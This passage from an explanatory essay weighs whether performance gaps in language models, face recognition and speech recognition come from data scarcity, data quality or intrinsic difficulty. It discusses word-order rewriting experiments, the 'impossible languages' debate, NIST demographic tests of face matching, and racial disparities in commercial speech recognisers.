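P(S) · P(V | S) · P(O | S, V) = P(S) · P(O | S) · P(V | S, O)

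Suppose the subject of "the nurse drank tea" takes 8 bits to predict. In an SVO language, the verb might take 5 bits and the object 3. In an SOV language, the object might take 6 bits and the verb 2. The total is 16 bits both times. But a model has to learn these probabilities from examples, and it may learn to predict a drink from "drank" sooner than "drank" from a drink. SVO would then be easier for transformers because of how they learn, but only in text with meaning. Arzt and colleagues can't rule this out with their experiments. They found that verbs were the hardest of the three parts to predict in the artificial languages and the easiest in the real ones, so meaning changes the task. But meaning is not a flaw in the data, so this result doesn't suggest that data quality is the cause.

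The artificial experiments also stop at 10 MB of text, while the SVO advantage appears at 100 MB and above, in larger models. The artificial rankings changed between 5 and 10 MB, so we don't know what they would have been at 1,000 MB.

Evidence on data quality is indirect because nobody assigned clean text to some languages and noisy text to others. Arzt and colleagues adjusted for how many resources each language has, how complex its words are, and how much of its training text came from web crawls. The adjustment reduced the growth in the SVO advantage from 0.049 to 0.038 bits for each eightfold increase in text. Resources explained about a fifth of the original growth, and the other two factors explained almost none. The remaining four fifths could come from unmeasured aspects of quality or from something else.

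Script is one possible explanation for the gap. In Arzt and colleagues' test set, 71% of SOV languages but only 19% of SVO languages use a non-alphabetic script. When they kept only languages with alphabets, the gap at 1,000 MB was 0.057 bits, compared with 0.13 in the full comparison. Only seven SOV languages remained, so the estimate is rough (the 95% interval runs from 0.011 to 0.131). Languages with no dominant order did almost exactly as well as SVO languages, and most of them are European, such as German, Dutch, Italian and Greek. The advantage may therefore have more to do with European languages and their text than with SVO order.

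A more direct test would be to take 1,000 MB of English, move every verb after its object and retrain the model. The content and quality of the text would stay the same. Researchers have run experiments like this with smaller collections.

### Rewriting English in other word orders

In *Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs with Synthetic Variations of Natural Languages*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Linzen (2019) rewrote about 35,000 *Wall Street Journal* sentences in all six orders of subject, verb and object. Experts had already annotated the grammatical structure of each sentence, so a program could find each verb's subject and object and move them. The researchers then removed one verb from each sentence and trained an LSTM to predict whether its subject and object were singular or plural. The table shows some of the results.

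| Version of English | Accuracy for subjects | Accuracy for objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| Rewritten as SVO | 95.4% | 87.3% |
| Rewritten as SOV | 90.6% | 79.2% |
| Rewritten as VOS | 89.5% | 84.0% |
| Rewritten as OVS | 95.7% | 83.7% |
| Random order for each sentence | 88.6% | 74.1% |

Rewriting English as SVO lowered accuracy for objects by 2.7 points, even though English already has SVO order. The program put the verb and object in fixed positions, so "took them out" became "took out them", and real English is more varied. If the rewriting lowers accuracy by a similar amount in the other versions, the effect of SOV order on objects is about 8 points, the difference between 87.3% for SVO and 79.2% for SOV. Comparing SOV with the original English would give almost 11 points.

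The low accuracy for subjects in the SOV version seems to come from the model. In that version the object stands between the subject and the verb, and the model often mistook the noun nearer the verb for the subject. To test this, Ravfogel and colleagues trained the model only on SOV sentences without an object. In those sentences the subject is both the first noun phrase and the one nearest the verb, so either rule would fit. The model learned the nearest-noun rule. When tested on sentences with an object, it was right about 93% of the time if the subject and object were both singular or both plural, but only about 60% of the time if they differed in number.

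Random order is different because part of its difficulty is irreducible for any learner. If the words in "the lawyer saw the doctor" could come in any order, there would be no way to tell who saw whom. When the researchers added endings that mark subjects and objects, accuracy with random order rose to 99.2% for subjects and 98.7% for objects.

White and Cotterell point out another weakness of rewritten English. Ravfogel and colleagues moved subjects, verbs and objects but kept the English order inside phrases, with prepositions before nouns and relative clauses after them. In real languages, the order inside phrases tends to correlate with the order of subject, verb and object, so an SOV sentence with English phrase order may be harder than one from a consistent SOV language.

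### When the rewriting adds noise

Large text collections have no expert annotations, so researchers rely on a parser, a program that works out each sentence's structure and sometimes gets it wrong. In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how often parsers make these mistakes. They rewrote 100 million words each of English and Japanese Wikipedia, reversing one kind of phrase at a time. In one version of English, "in the house" became "the house in". Using two languages with opposite word orders helped them separate the effect of mixing orders from a general advantage for English order.

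Annotators checked samples of the swaps. The share of correct swaps ranged from 55% for one kind of phrase in Japanese to 96% for one kind in English. Many of the errors were small, and the annotators still gave the rewritten sentences average scores above 4 out of 5.

Errors like these can look like intrinsic difficulty. Suppose a program reverses 80% of verbs and objects and leaves the rest in their original order at random. Even a perfect predictor then has to guess the order each time, at a cost of

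−0.8 · log2(0.8) − 0.2 · log2(0.2) ≈ 0.72 bits

for every verb with an object. In the original text the order is nearly always the same, so the cost is close to zero. The rewritten language would have a higher loss however much text the model had, although its intended grammar is no harder to predict. Real parser errors are less random than this, and a model can learn some of them.

By the end of training, the models' perplexities in the rewritten and unaltered languages were mostly similar. Of the ten comparisons, only the one for English with verbs and objects reversed showed a significant difference, and 74% of the checked swaps there were correct. But each comparison had just six pairs of models, so the test that Xu and colleagues used can reach the 5% level only if all six pairs differ in the same direction. The other nine results are therefore weak evidence of equality.

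Models learned more slowly on the rewritten versions of English, and in both languages they were less accurate at choosing the correct order of the altered phrases. These results are less certain than their p-values suggest, because the tests count 12 stages of the same training run as separate cases. Taken at face value, the results show a gap on equal amounts of data that shrinks as training continues. Xu and colleagues concede that noise from the rewriting may explain some or all of their findings. They also trained models on text with the punctuation removed but no phrases swapped, which controls for the effects of cleaning the text but not for parser errors. Adding parser-like errors to the unaltered text would be a closer control.

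### "Impossible" languages

In 2023, the linguist Noam Chomsky and two colleagues argued that language models learn impossible languages, which no human could acquire, as easily as real ones. The dispute that followed is mainly about what models can reveal about the human mind, but its experiments also test how error changes with a language's structure when the amount of text stays the same.

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, altered a collection of English text in several ways and trained five GPT-2 models on each version.

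| Alteration | Perplexity compared with English |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the tokens of each sentence at random | Highest |
| Use one fixed shuffle for all sentences of the same length | Next highest |
| Shuffle within groups of 3, 5 or 10 tokens | Higher, especially for larger groups |
| Reverse all or part of each sentence | Slightly higher |
| Move the verb's singular or plural marker four words or tokens to the right | Almost the same |

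Kallini and colleagues compared the last two alterations with English that had a similar marker added. The reversed text and its comparison text had a marker at the same random position in each sentence. For the moved verb marker, the comparison text had the marker straight after the verb. English or its close equivalent had the lowest perplexity every time, which they take as evidence against Chomsky's claim. Moving the verb marker hardly changed overall perplexity, so they also measured how well the models predicted the marker itself. The models predicted it best when it came straight after the verb.

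The largest gap in the table shows little about GPT-2, because even a perfect predictor needs extra bits when word order is random. Ten different words have 10!, or about 3.6 million, possible orders, so a random order can add up to log2(10!) ≈ 21.8 bits for the sentence. Bowers and Mitchell (2025) make this objection without the calculation in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, writing that a random shuffle leaves no structure to learn.

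A fixed shuffle is different because anyone who knows the rule can undo it, so the best possible loss for the whole sentence is the same as in English. Bowers and Mitchell object that each sentence length has its own order, so the model has to learn many random languages at once. This is partly data scarcity. With 40 equally common sentence lengths, the model would see each order in only 2.5% of sentences. Two datasets of equal size can therefore give a model very different amounts of evidence about the rules it needs to learn.

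Bowers and Mitchell put more weight on the alterations that made little difference. GPT-2 learned reversed English almost as well as English, although no human language works that way. They therefore conclude that models lack the inborn biases that help people learn languages.

In *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, Hunter (2024) objects to the experiment with the verb marker. Linguists have long observed that grammatical rules refer to phrases and never to the number of words, so a fair test would compare a rule about counting words with a rule about phrases. The table shows the difference, with S for the singular marker.

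| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Straight after the verb | He clean S the bookshelf with glee |
| Four words after the verb | He clean the bookshelf with glee S |
| After the verb's object | He clean the bookshelf S with glee |

Kallini and colleagues compared the rules in the first two rows. Those rules differ in whether the model has to count, but also in how far the marker is from the verb, and greater distance might make any marker harder to predict. Hunter proposes comparing the rules in the last two rows, which both separate the marker from the verb. That comparison requires identifying the object, but linguists disagree about which phrase counts as the object in some sentences, and a parser would sometimes misidentify it.

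Another objection, made in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), is that the ordering of the languages from less to more impossible is arbitrary, because it isn't based on any measure of how far each language departs from the rules of human grammar.

### Nine languages instead of one

In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) altered text from nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, in six ways each. They compared the average perplexity during training on each altered version with that on the unaltered text. The unaltered text had lower perplexity in 28 of the 54 comparisons, close to the 27 expected by chance (p = 0.892).

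The total combines alterations that had different results. When the researchers swapped neighbouring tokens throughout the sentence, the unaltered version did better in eight of the nine languages. When they swapped only the first and third tokens, or reversed the whole sentence, it did better in two. Counting wins also weights tiny and large differences equally, and many of the curves nearly coincide. The near-even split is therefore good evidence against the claim that every unnatural alteration makes a language harder for GPT-2, but it is not evidence that none does.

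Ziv and colleagues trained 81 models, one for each version of each language, at roughly an hour each. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell which of the small differences are due to chance. Some of their English results also disagree with those of Kallini and colleagues, who used a different tokeniser, training text and training settings. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that these choices could have reversed some results, but argue that a real bias in the model should survive such changes. If changing the settings reverses a gap between two versions of English, the gap came from the study's design.

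Perplexity also differed much more between languages than between versions of one language. Russian and Italian had higher perplexities than every altered version of the other languages. This can't show that Russian is harder than shuffled English, because perplexity per word isn't comparable between languages.

Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, defend the approach without arguing that current models share human biases. They consider cases where models and people differ useful too. They propose training models on pairs of possible and impossible languages, using the results to form hypotheses about people, and then changing the models and testing them again. For example, limiting a model's memory for earlier words might make it more sensitive to distance, as people are. A ranking of languages from GPT-2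 alone would therefore be only a starting point. Kallini and Potts welcome Hunter's pairs as candidates for new tests.

### From a grammar to a real language

When the amount and content of the text are equal and the rewriting is accurate, a performance gap between two grammars reflects a property of the learner. Ravfogel and colleagues traced the gap to their model's tendency to take the nearest noun as the subject, and a learner without that tendency might show no gap. White and Cotterell's LSTMs and transformers had difficulty with different word orders, and neither result measures the true difficulty of those orders.

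Such results don't give a reliable estimate of how hard a real language is. Arzt and colleagues classify Telugu as SOV with all five switches set to left-branching, so it has a close match among their artificial languages. But SOV had the lowest average perplexity at 5 MB and was among the three highest at 10 MB, so an estimate for Telugu would depend on how much training data the researcher chose. It would also leave out Telugu's script, word endings and vocabulary.

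Adding up the effects of separate features would not work either, because features change each other's effects. In Arzt and colleagues' experiments, putting the clause after a verb like "say" helped languages with the subject before the verb, but not those with the verb first. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments, the model was right about only 89.5% of subjects in VOS English, but 98.9% once nouns had case endings that showed their role. Real languages often combine such features. SOV languages, including Telugu, mark case more often than others. If a researcher measured how much SOV order hurts performance in English, which has almost no case endings, and applied the result to Telugu, they would probably overestimate how much that order contributes to Telugu's gap.

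## Natural experiments in face and speech recognition

Researchers can't copy a face or an accent into new symbols as they can a language, so much of the evidence on face and speech recognition comes from existing differences between developers. For example, companies in China and Germany probably train on different faces. Comparing their systems on the same photographs is a natural experiment, in which researchers observe the result of a difference in training data that they didn't create.

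### What a crossover rules out

Suppose European and East Asian developers test their systems on the same two sets of photographs, with these invented error rates:

| | European faces | East Asian faces | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| European systems | 4% | 10% | 6 points |
| East Asian systems | 7% | 5% | −2 points |
| Average | 5.5% | 7.5% | 2 points |

The group effect is the average gap of 2 points. The developer effect is 1 point, because the European systems average 7% and the East Asian ones 6%. The interaction is the change in the gap from one developer to the other:

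gap with European systems = 2 + 4 = 6

gap with East Asian systems = 2 − 4 = −2

If East Asian faces were inherently harder to recognize, that would push both gaps in the same direction, so it can't explain why one is positive and the other negative. Something that differs between the developers must matter, and training data is the obvious candidate. The same kind of crossover appeared in the friendship puzzle, where Gemini 3 Flash did better in English and GLM-5.1 did better in Chinese.

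East Asian faces could still be somewhat harder to recognise. The 2-point group effect might come from intrinsic difficulty, a flaw in the test, or data scarcity that both kinds of developer share. If East Asian developers trained on many European faces while European developers trained on few East Asian ones, the average gap would favour European faces even if both groups were equally hard.

The argument is secure only if the gap changes sign, so that the group with the higher error rate in one system has the lower rate in the other, because this reversal appears whether the researcher subtracts the error rates or divides them. If one system has error rates of 1% and 2% and another has 10% and 20%, the gap grows from 1 point to 10, but the second group's error rate is twice the first's in both systems. There is then an interaction if the researcher subtracts, but not if the researcher divides.

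### Western and East Asian algorithms

A face verification algorithm gives two photographs a similarity score and accepts them as the same person if the score reaches a threshold. It makes a false match when it accepts photographs of two different people, and a false non-match when it rejects two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

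Phillips, Jiang and colleagues (2011), in *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, looked for a crossover among 13 algorithms from a 2006 competition. The organiser was the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Five algorithms came from China, Japan and Korea, and eight from France, Germany and the United States. The researchers combined each set into a single algorithm by putting the scores on a common scale and adding them:

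combined score = Σ_k (s_k − median_k) / MAD_k

Here s_k is algorithm k's score for a pair of photographs, and MAD_k is the median distance of its scores from their own median.

The first test used about 3.4 million pairs of photographs of White people and 205,000 pairs of East Asian people. At the low false-match rates that security systems need, the Western combination was more accurate on White faces and the East Asian combination was more accurate on East Asian faces.

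Some of the pairs in this test joined people of different sex or age, who are easier to tell apart. Such choices can change measured accuracy substantially, as O'Toole, Phillips and colleagues (2011) found in *Demographic Effects on Estimates of Automatic Face Recognition Performance* when they varied the race of the non-matching people. For a second test, Phillips and colleagues therefore picked 40 pairs of young adults from each group, with each pair of the same sex. They measured AUC, which covers every possible threshold. Both combinations now did better on White faces, the Western one by a much larger margin.

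The second test is weaker evidence, because the gap shrank without changing sign. It is also small, with 20 matching and 20 non-matching pairs, so an AUC near 0.8 has a margin of error of about 0.14. The researchers also chose pairs that roughly half the competition's algorithms got right, which partly determined the overall difficulty of each set.

The advantage also shifted from East Asian faces in the first test to White faces in the second. Phillips and colleagues think the first result came from the test's strict false-match rates. They consider two explanations for the second equally valid: the White faces in this collection may have been easier to tell apart, or all the algorithms may have had more training on White faces. The developers had all taken part in an earlier NIST programme whose dataset was 70% White and 22% East Asian, and probably used it.

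Human results on the same 80 pairs somewhat support the second explanation. Among 26 students in Texas, White students did much better on White faces and East Asian students slightly better on East Asian ones, but neither set was significantly harder overall. Phillips and colleagues also cite reviews of many human experiments that found no race's faces inherently harder to tell apart than another's.

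This design holds the photographs fixed but does not control for differences between developers, including their methods and the populations they tuned their products for. The crossover fits the data scarcity explanation well, but the researchers received the algorithms as finished programs and could not see what data any of them had been trained on.

### Faces from 24 countries

NIST later repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, ran 126 verification algorithms on 195 billion pairs of different people born in 24 countries. The photographs were good-quality portraits from applications for immigration benefits. Each algorithm used one threshold for everyone, set to give 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons among White men in US police photographs.

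Across all the study's tests, false-match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. False matches were generally most common among people born in Africa and East Asia and least common among Eastern Europeans. The table shows how often two algorithms, one from Imperial College London and one from the Chinese company Yitu, matched two different men aged 35 to 50 from the same country.

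| Country of birth | Imperial-002 | Yitu-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 31,000 |
| China | 1 in 980 | 1 in 34,000 |
| Japan | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 7,200 |
| India | 1 in 3,800 | 1 in 22,000 |
| Nigeria | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 9,100 |

Imperial-002 was about 30 times as likely to falsely match two Chinese men as two Polish men, while Yitu-003 had almost the same false-match rate for both groups. Anatomical differences therefore don't make a gap of this size unavoidable. Grother and colleagues likewise conclude from the results of algorithms developed in China that high false-match rates for East Asians are not inevitable.

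The table doesn't show a crossover, but one would be hard to see because NIST set each algorithm's threshold to give the same false-match rate on White men in the police photographs. The rate for Polish men will therefore tend to be close to that target. If a Chinese algorithm were worse at recognising Europeans, this would appear mainly as false non-matches. Phillips and colleagues instead compared the groups at equal false-match rates, which in effect gives each group its own threshold. The two methods can produce very different gaps between groups. In *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms* (2019), all four algorithms needed a higher threshold for East Asian faces than for White ones to reach the same false-match rate.

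Yitu's results also don't show whether Chinese and Polish faces are equally hard to learn. The company reported in 2017 that its training data included about a billion photographs of Chinese nationals. If it had far fewer photographs of Poles, it could have reached equal rates even if Chinese faces need more data. The results are evidence of what an algorithm can achieve with a great deal of data, so they bear more on the limiting gap than on the equal-data gap.

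The rest of the column only partly fits an explanation based on training data. Yitu's false-match rate was almost five times as high for Japanese men as for Chinese men, as we would expect if its East Asian photographs were mostly Chinese. But it also did several times better than Imperial-002 on Indian and Nigerian men, which an advantage on local faces can't explain. Yitu may have had more varied data or a better method.

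### Place of development is a rough stand-in for data

Only some Chinese algorithms did well on Chinese faces, which suggests that a developer's location does not determine its training data. Those from Megvii, Hikvision, Dahua and several other developers did well, but those from SenseTime, DeepGlint and Alphaface had the usual high false-match rates across East Asia. The few algorithms from India and Bangladesh did not do better on South Asian faces either.

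The South Asian result could mean that those developers had little local data, or that they had it and it didn't help. These two explanations have opposite implications for whether data scarcity is the cause. Developers anywhere can download the same public collections of photographs, and a multinational may do its research, or get its data, outside its home country. A developer with plenty of local photographs may also train in a way that doesn't use them well.

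A developer's location can affect its design choices as well as its training data. A company selling to Chinese airports will test its product on Chinese travellers and fix the errors it finds, so its advantage could come partly from those fixes and not only from the amount of data. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to train one algorithm on different mixtures of faces, as researchers did with medical images in the allocation experiments.

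### NIST's results since 2019

The gaps still exist, but their size depends heavily on the algorithm. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, covers algorithms that search a database for a face. A false alarm occurs when the search returns a match for someone who is not in the database. With one algorithm, searches for East Asian women caused about 200 times as many false alarms as searches for Eastern European women. With another, the rate for West African women was 19 times the rate for Eastern European women. With a third, no group's rate was more than 3 times the rate for Eastern European women.

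The database itself produces part of these differences. It contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women, and a search has more chances of a false match when more similar people are in the database. If each comparison is independent and false matches occur only within a group, then

false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − m)^N

where N is the number of people from the group in the database and m is the false-match rate for a single comparison. NIST sets the threshold so that the false alarm rate for Eastern European women is 0.2%. Solving for m turns the 200-fold gap into one of about 75-fold, and the 19-fold gap into one of about 50-fold. The corrected gaps are much closer to each other than the raw ones. Some search algorithms don't work by making separate comparisons, however, and the formula doesn't apply to them.

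In comparisons of two photographs, the algorithm Innovatrics-011 wrongly matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 1,550 pairs of Ghanaian men. With some exceptions, NIST still finds more false matches among Asian and African faces, women, the old and the very young, but it says some developers have reduced the differences since 2019.

NIST has also become more willing to name a cause. In 2019, Grother and colleagues wrote that they had made no attempt to explain the gaps. The newer document attributes the false-match gaps to a lack of diverse training data and to training that doesn't aim for equal false-match rates. Only the first is data scarcity; the second is a design effect. Both are plausible, but NIST tests finished algorithms, so its measurements can't show how much each contributes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* makes the more cautious claim that under-representation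 in training can produce such a gap.

### The same algorithms with different photographs

False non-matches have a different pattern, and here NIST's data supports a second natural experiment. The algorithms stay the same while the photographs change.

| Photographs | False non-matches |
|---|---|
| US police portraits | Lowest for Black people, higher for Asian people and American Indians |
| Border-crossing photographs | Generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean |
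| Application portraits | So rare that differences are hard to measure |

An algorithm's training data is the same in all three rows, so a shortage of African faces in it can't by itself explain why the ranking changes. Grother and colleagues point to image quality. Police photographers follow a standard designed to produce good portraits of people of every race, while border cameras take pictures quickly and in worse conditions. Poor lighting can leave dark skin underexposed, and a camera at the wrong height captures a very tall or short person's face at a bad angle. Better photography would fix such errors, and more training data might only partly make up for them.

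The comparison is imperfect because Black Americans in police records and travellers born in Africa are different populations. The time between two police photographs may also differ between groups, which matters because ageing causes many false non-matches. Data scarcity and image quality may also interact, so that an algorithm trained on few African faces performs worse on underexposed ones.

False matches occur even in excellent photographs, so image quality can't be their main cause. Hair coverings also fail to explain them in at least one case. Nearly all the algorithms had their highest false-match rates among Somalis, and most Somali women in the photographs wore a headdress that left only the face visible. But the rate was also very high for Somali men, who almost never wore one. The cause remains unknown, though Grother and colleagues rejected mislabelled photographs as an explanation,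 partly because Somalis also matched Ethiopians unusually often.

### Women, men and balanced training data

False matches were 2 to 5 times as common among women as among men for most of NIST's algorithms and datasets. A crossover is poorly suited to explaining this gap because every country has about as many women as men, so no country's developers would have mostly female faces to train on. A gap that appears everywhere could be intrinsic, or it could arise because every developer has the same shortage of female faces.

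Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance in Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, tested whether gender imbalance in training data explains the accuracy gap between men and women. They trained a neural network on seven mixtures of photographs of men and women, using two training datasets and three loss functions, for a total of 42 training runs. Equal numbers of photographs did not produce equal accuracy. The gap was smallest when the training set contained more photographs of men than of women, but that mixture did not give the highest accuracy for either sex.

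This design holds constant the method and the mixture of faces, which Phillips and colleagues could not do. It is good evidence that women's smaller share of the usual datasets doesn't explain the gap. However, it doesn't control for the content of the photographs. If hair covers more of women's faces, the network has less visible face to learn from in a thousand photographs of women than in a thousand of men.

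In *Is Face Recognition Sexist? No, Gendered Hairstyles and Biology Are* (2020), Albiero and Bowyer compared test photographs with equal amounts of visible face and found that the gap in false non-matches reversed, with women having fewer than men. Women's higher rate in the original comparison therefore came from what the photographs showed. For false matches, they found that images of two different women tend to be more alike than images of two different men, which may be a real difference in difficulty. But similarity depends on which features are measured, and a network that learned to use other features might distinguish women more easily.

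### Black and White speakers of American English

Speech recognition has a gap that looked much the same in every major American system. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, gave interviews with 73 Black and 42 White speakers to systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They matched the recordings by the speakers' age and gender, and measured

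word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / (words in a human transcript)

The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. Microsoft's system had the lowest rates, 27% and 15%, and Apple's had the highest, 45% and 23%. These systems date from 2019, so the figures don't describe current products, but the study's method of narrowing down the cause is still useful.

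A traditional speech recogniser has two parts. The acoustic model estimates how well the sounds fit a sequence of words, and the language model estimates how likely that sequence is in the first place. The system chooses the words W that maximise

P(sounds | W) · P(W)

Black speakers might have higher error rates because the acoustic model handles their pronunciation badly, or because the language model assigns too low a probability to the vocabulary and grammar of African American English. Koenecke and colleagues therefore compared error rates on short phrases that a Black and a White speaker had both said word for word. The language model's probability for the phrase, P(W), is then the same for both speakers. The error rate for Black speakers was still about twice as high, so much of the problem lies in the acoustic model. Vocabulary was also an unlikely cause, since the systems' vocabularies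 included nearly all the words that either group used.

A phrase that speakers of both groups happened to use is less likely to contain grammar particular to African American English, so comparing matched phrases can't rule out grammar as a cause of some errors. Matching phrases also doesn't control for recording conditions. Different projects interviewed the Black speakers, who came from three places in the eastern United States, and the White speakers, who came from two in California. Differences in microphones or background noise would affect the acoustic model too.

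Even if the recordings were equally good, a fault in the acoustic model could be due to scarcity or difficulty. The model may have been trained on too few Black speakers, or some pronunciations may be harder to recognise. If a speaker drops the last consonant of "past", for example, any listener needs context to tell it from "pass". All five companies are American and probably trained their systems on similar speech, so their agreement doesn't favour either explanation. A crossover test would need a system trained mainly on African American English, to see whether White speakers then had the higher error rate.

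### Adding dialect data

The more direct test is to train the model on more speech from the group it recognises less well and measure how much of the gap closes. Transcribed recordings of African American English are rare. In *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023), Garg, Huo and colleagues at Google therefore trained a classifier to detect the dialect from sound. They used its output and speakers' approximate location to select recordings from a large untranscribed collection, then trained an existing recogniser further on them. The difference in word error rate between African American and mainstream American English fell by 38.5%, and recognition of mainstream speech did not get worse.

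The researchers changed the training data but kept the recogniser's design, so the result is good evidence that a lack of usable dialect speech caused a substantial part of the gap. As with Chichewa, the rest of the gap isn't necessarily due to intrinsic difficulty. Nobody had transcribed the added recordings, so training relied on machine transcripts, which are likely to contain more errors in the dialect the system recognises badly. Accurate transcripts or a larger collection might have closed more of the gap.

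Recordings of people who speak both dialects would help with the rest. If the same person read the same sentences in each dialect into the same microphone, the voice, words and recording quality would be the same. Any remaining gap would have to come from pronunciation, and researchers could track how it changed as they added more transcribed speech.
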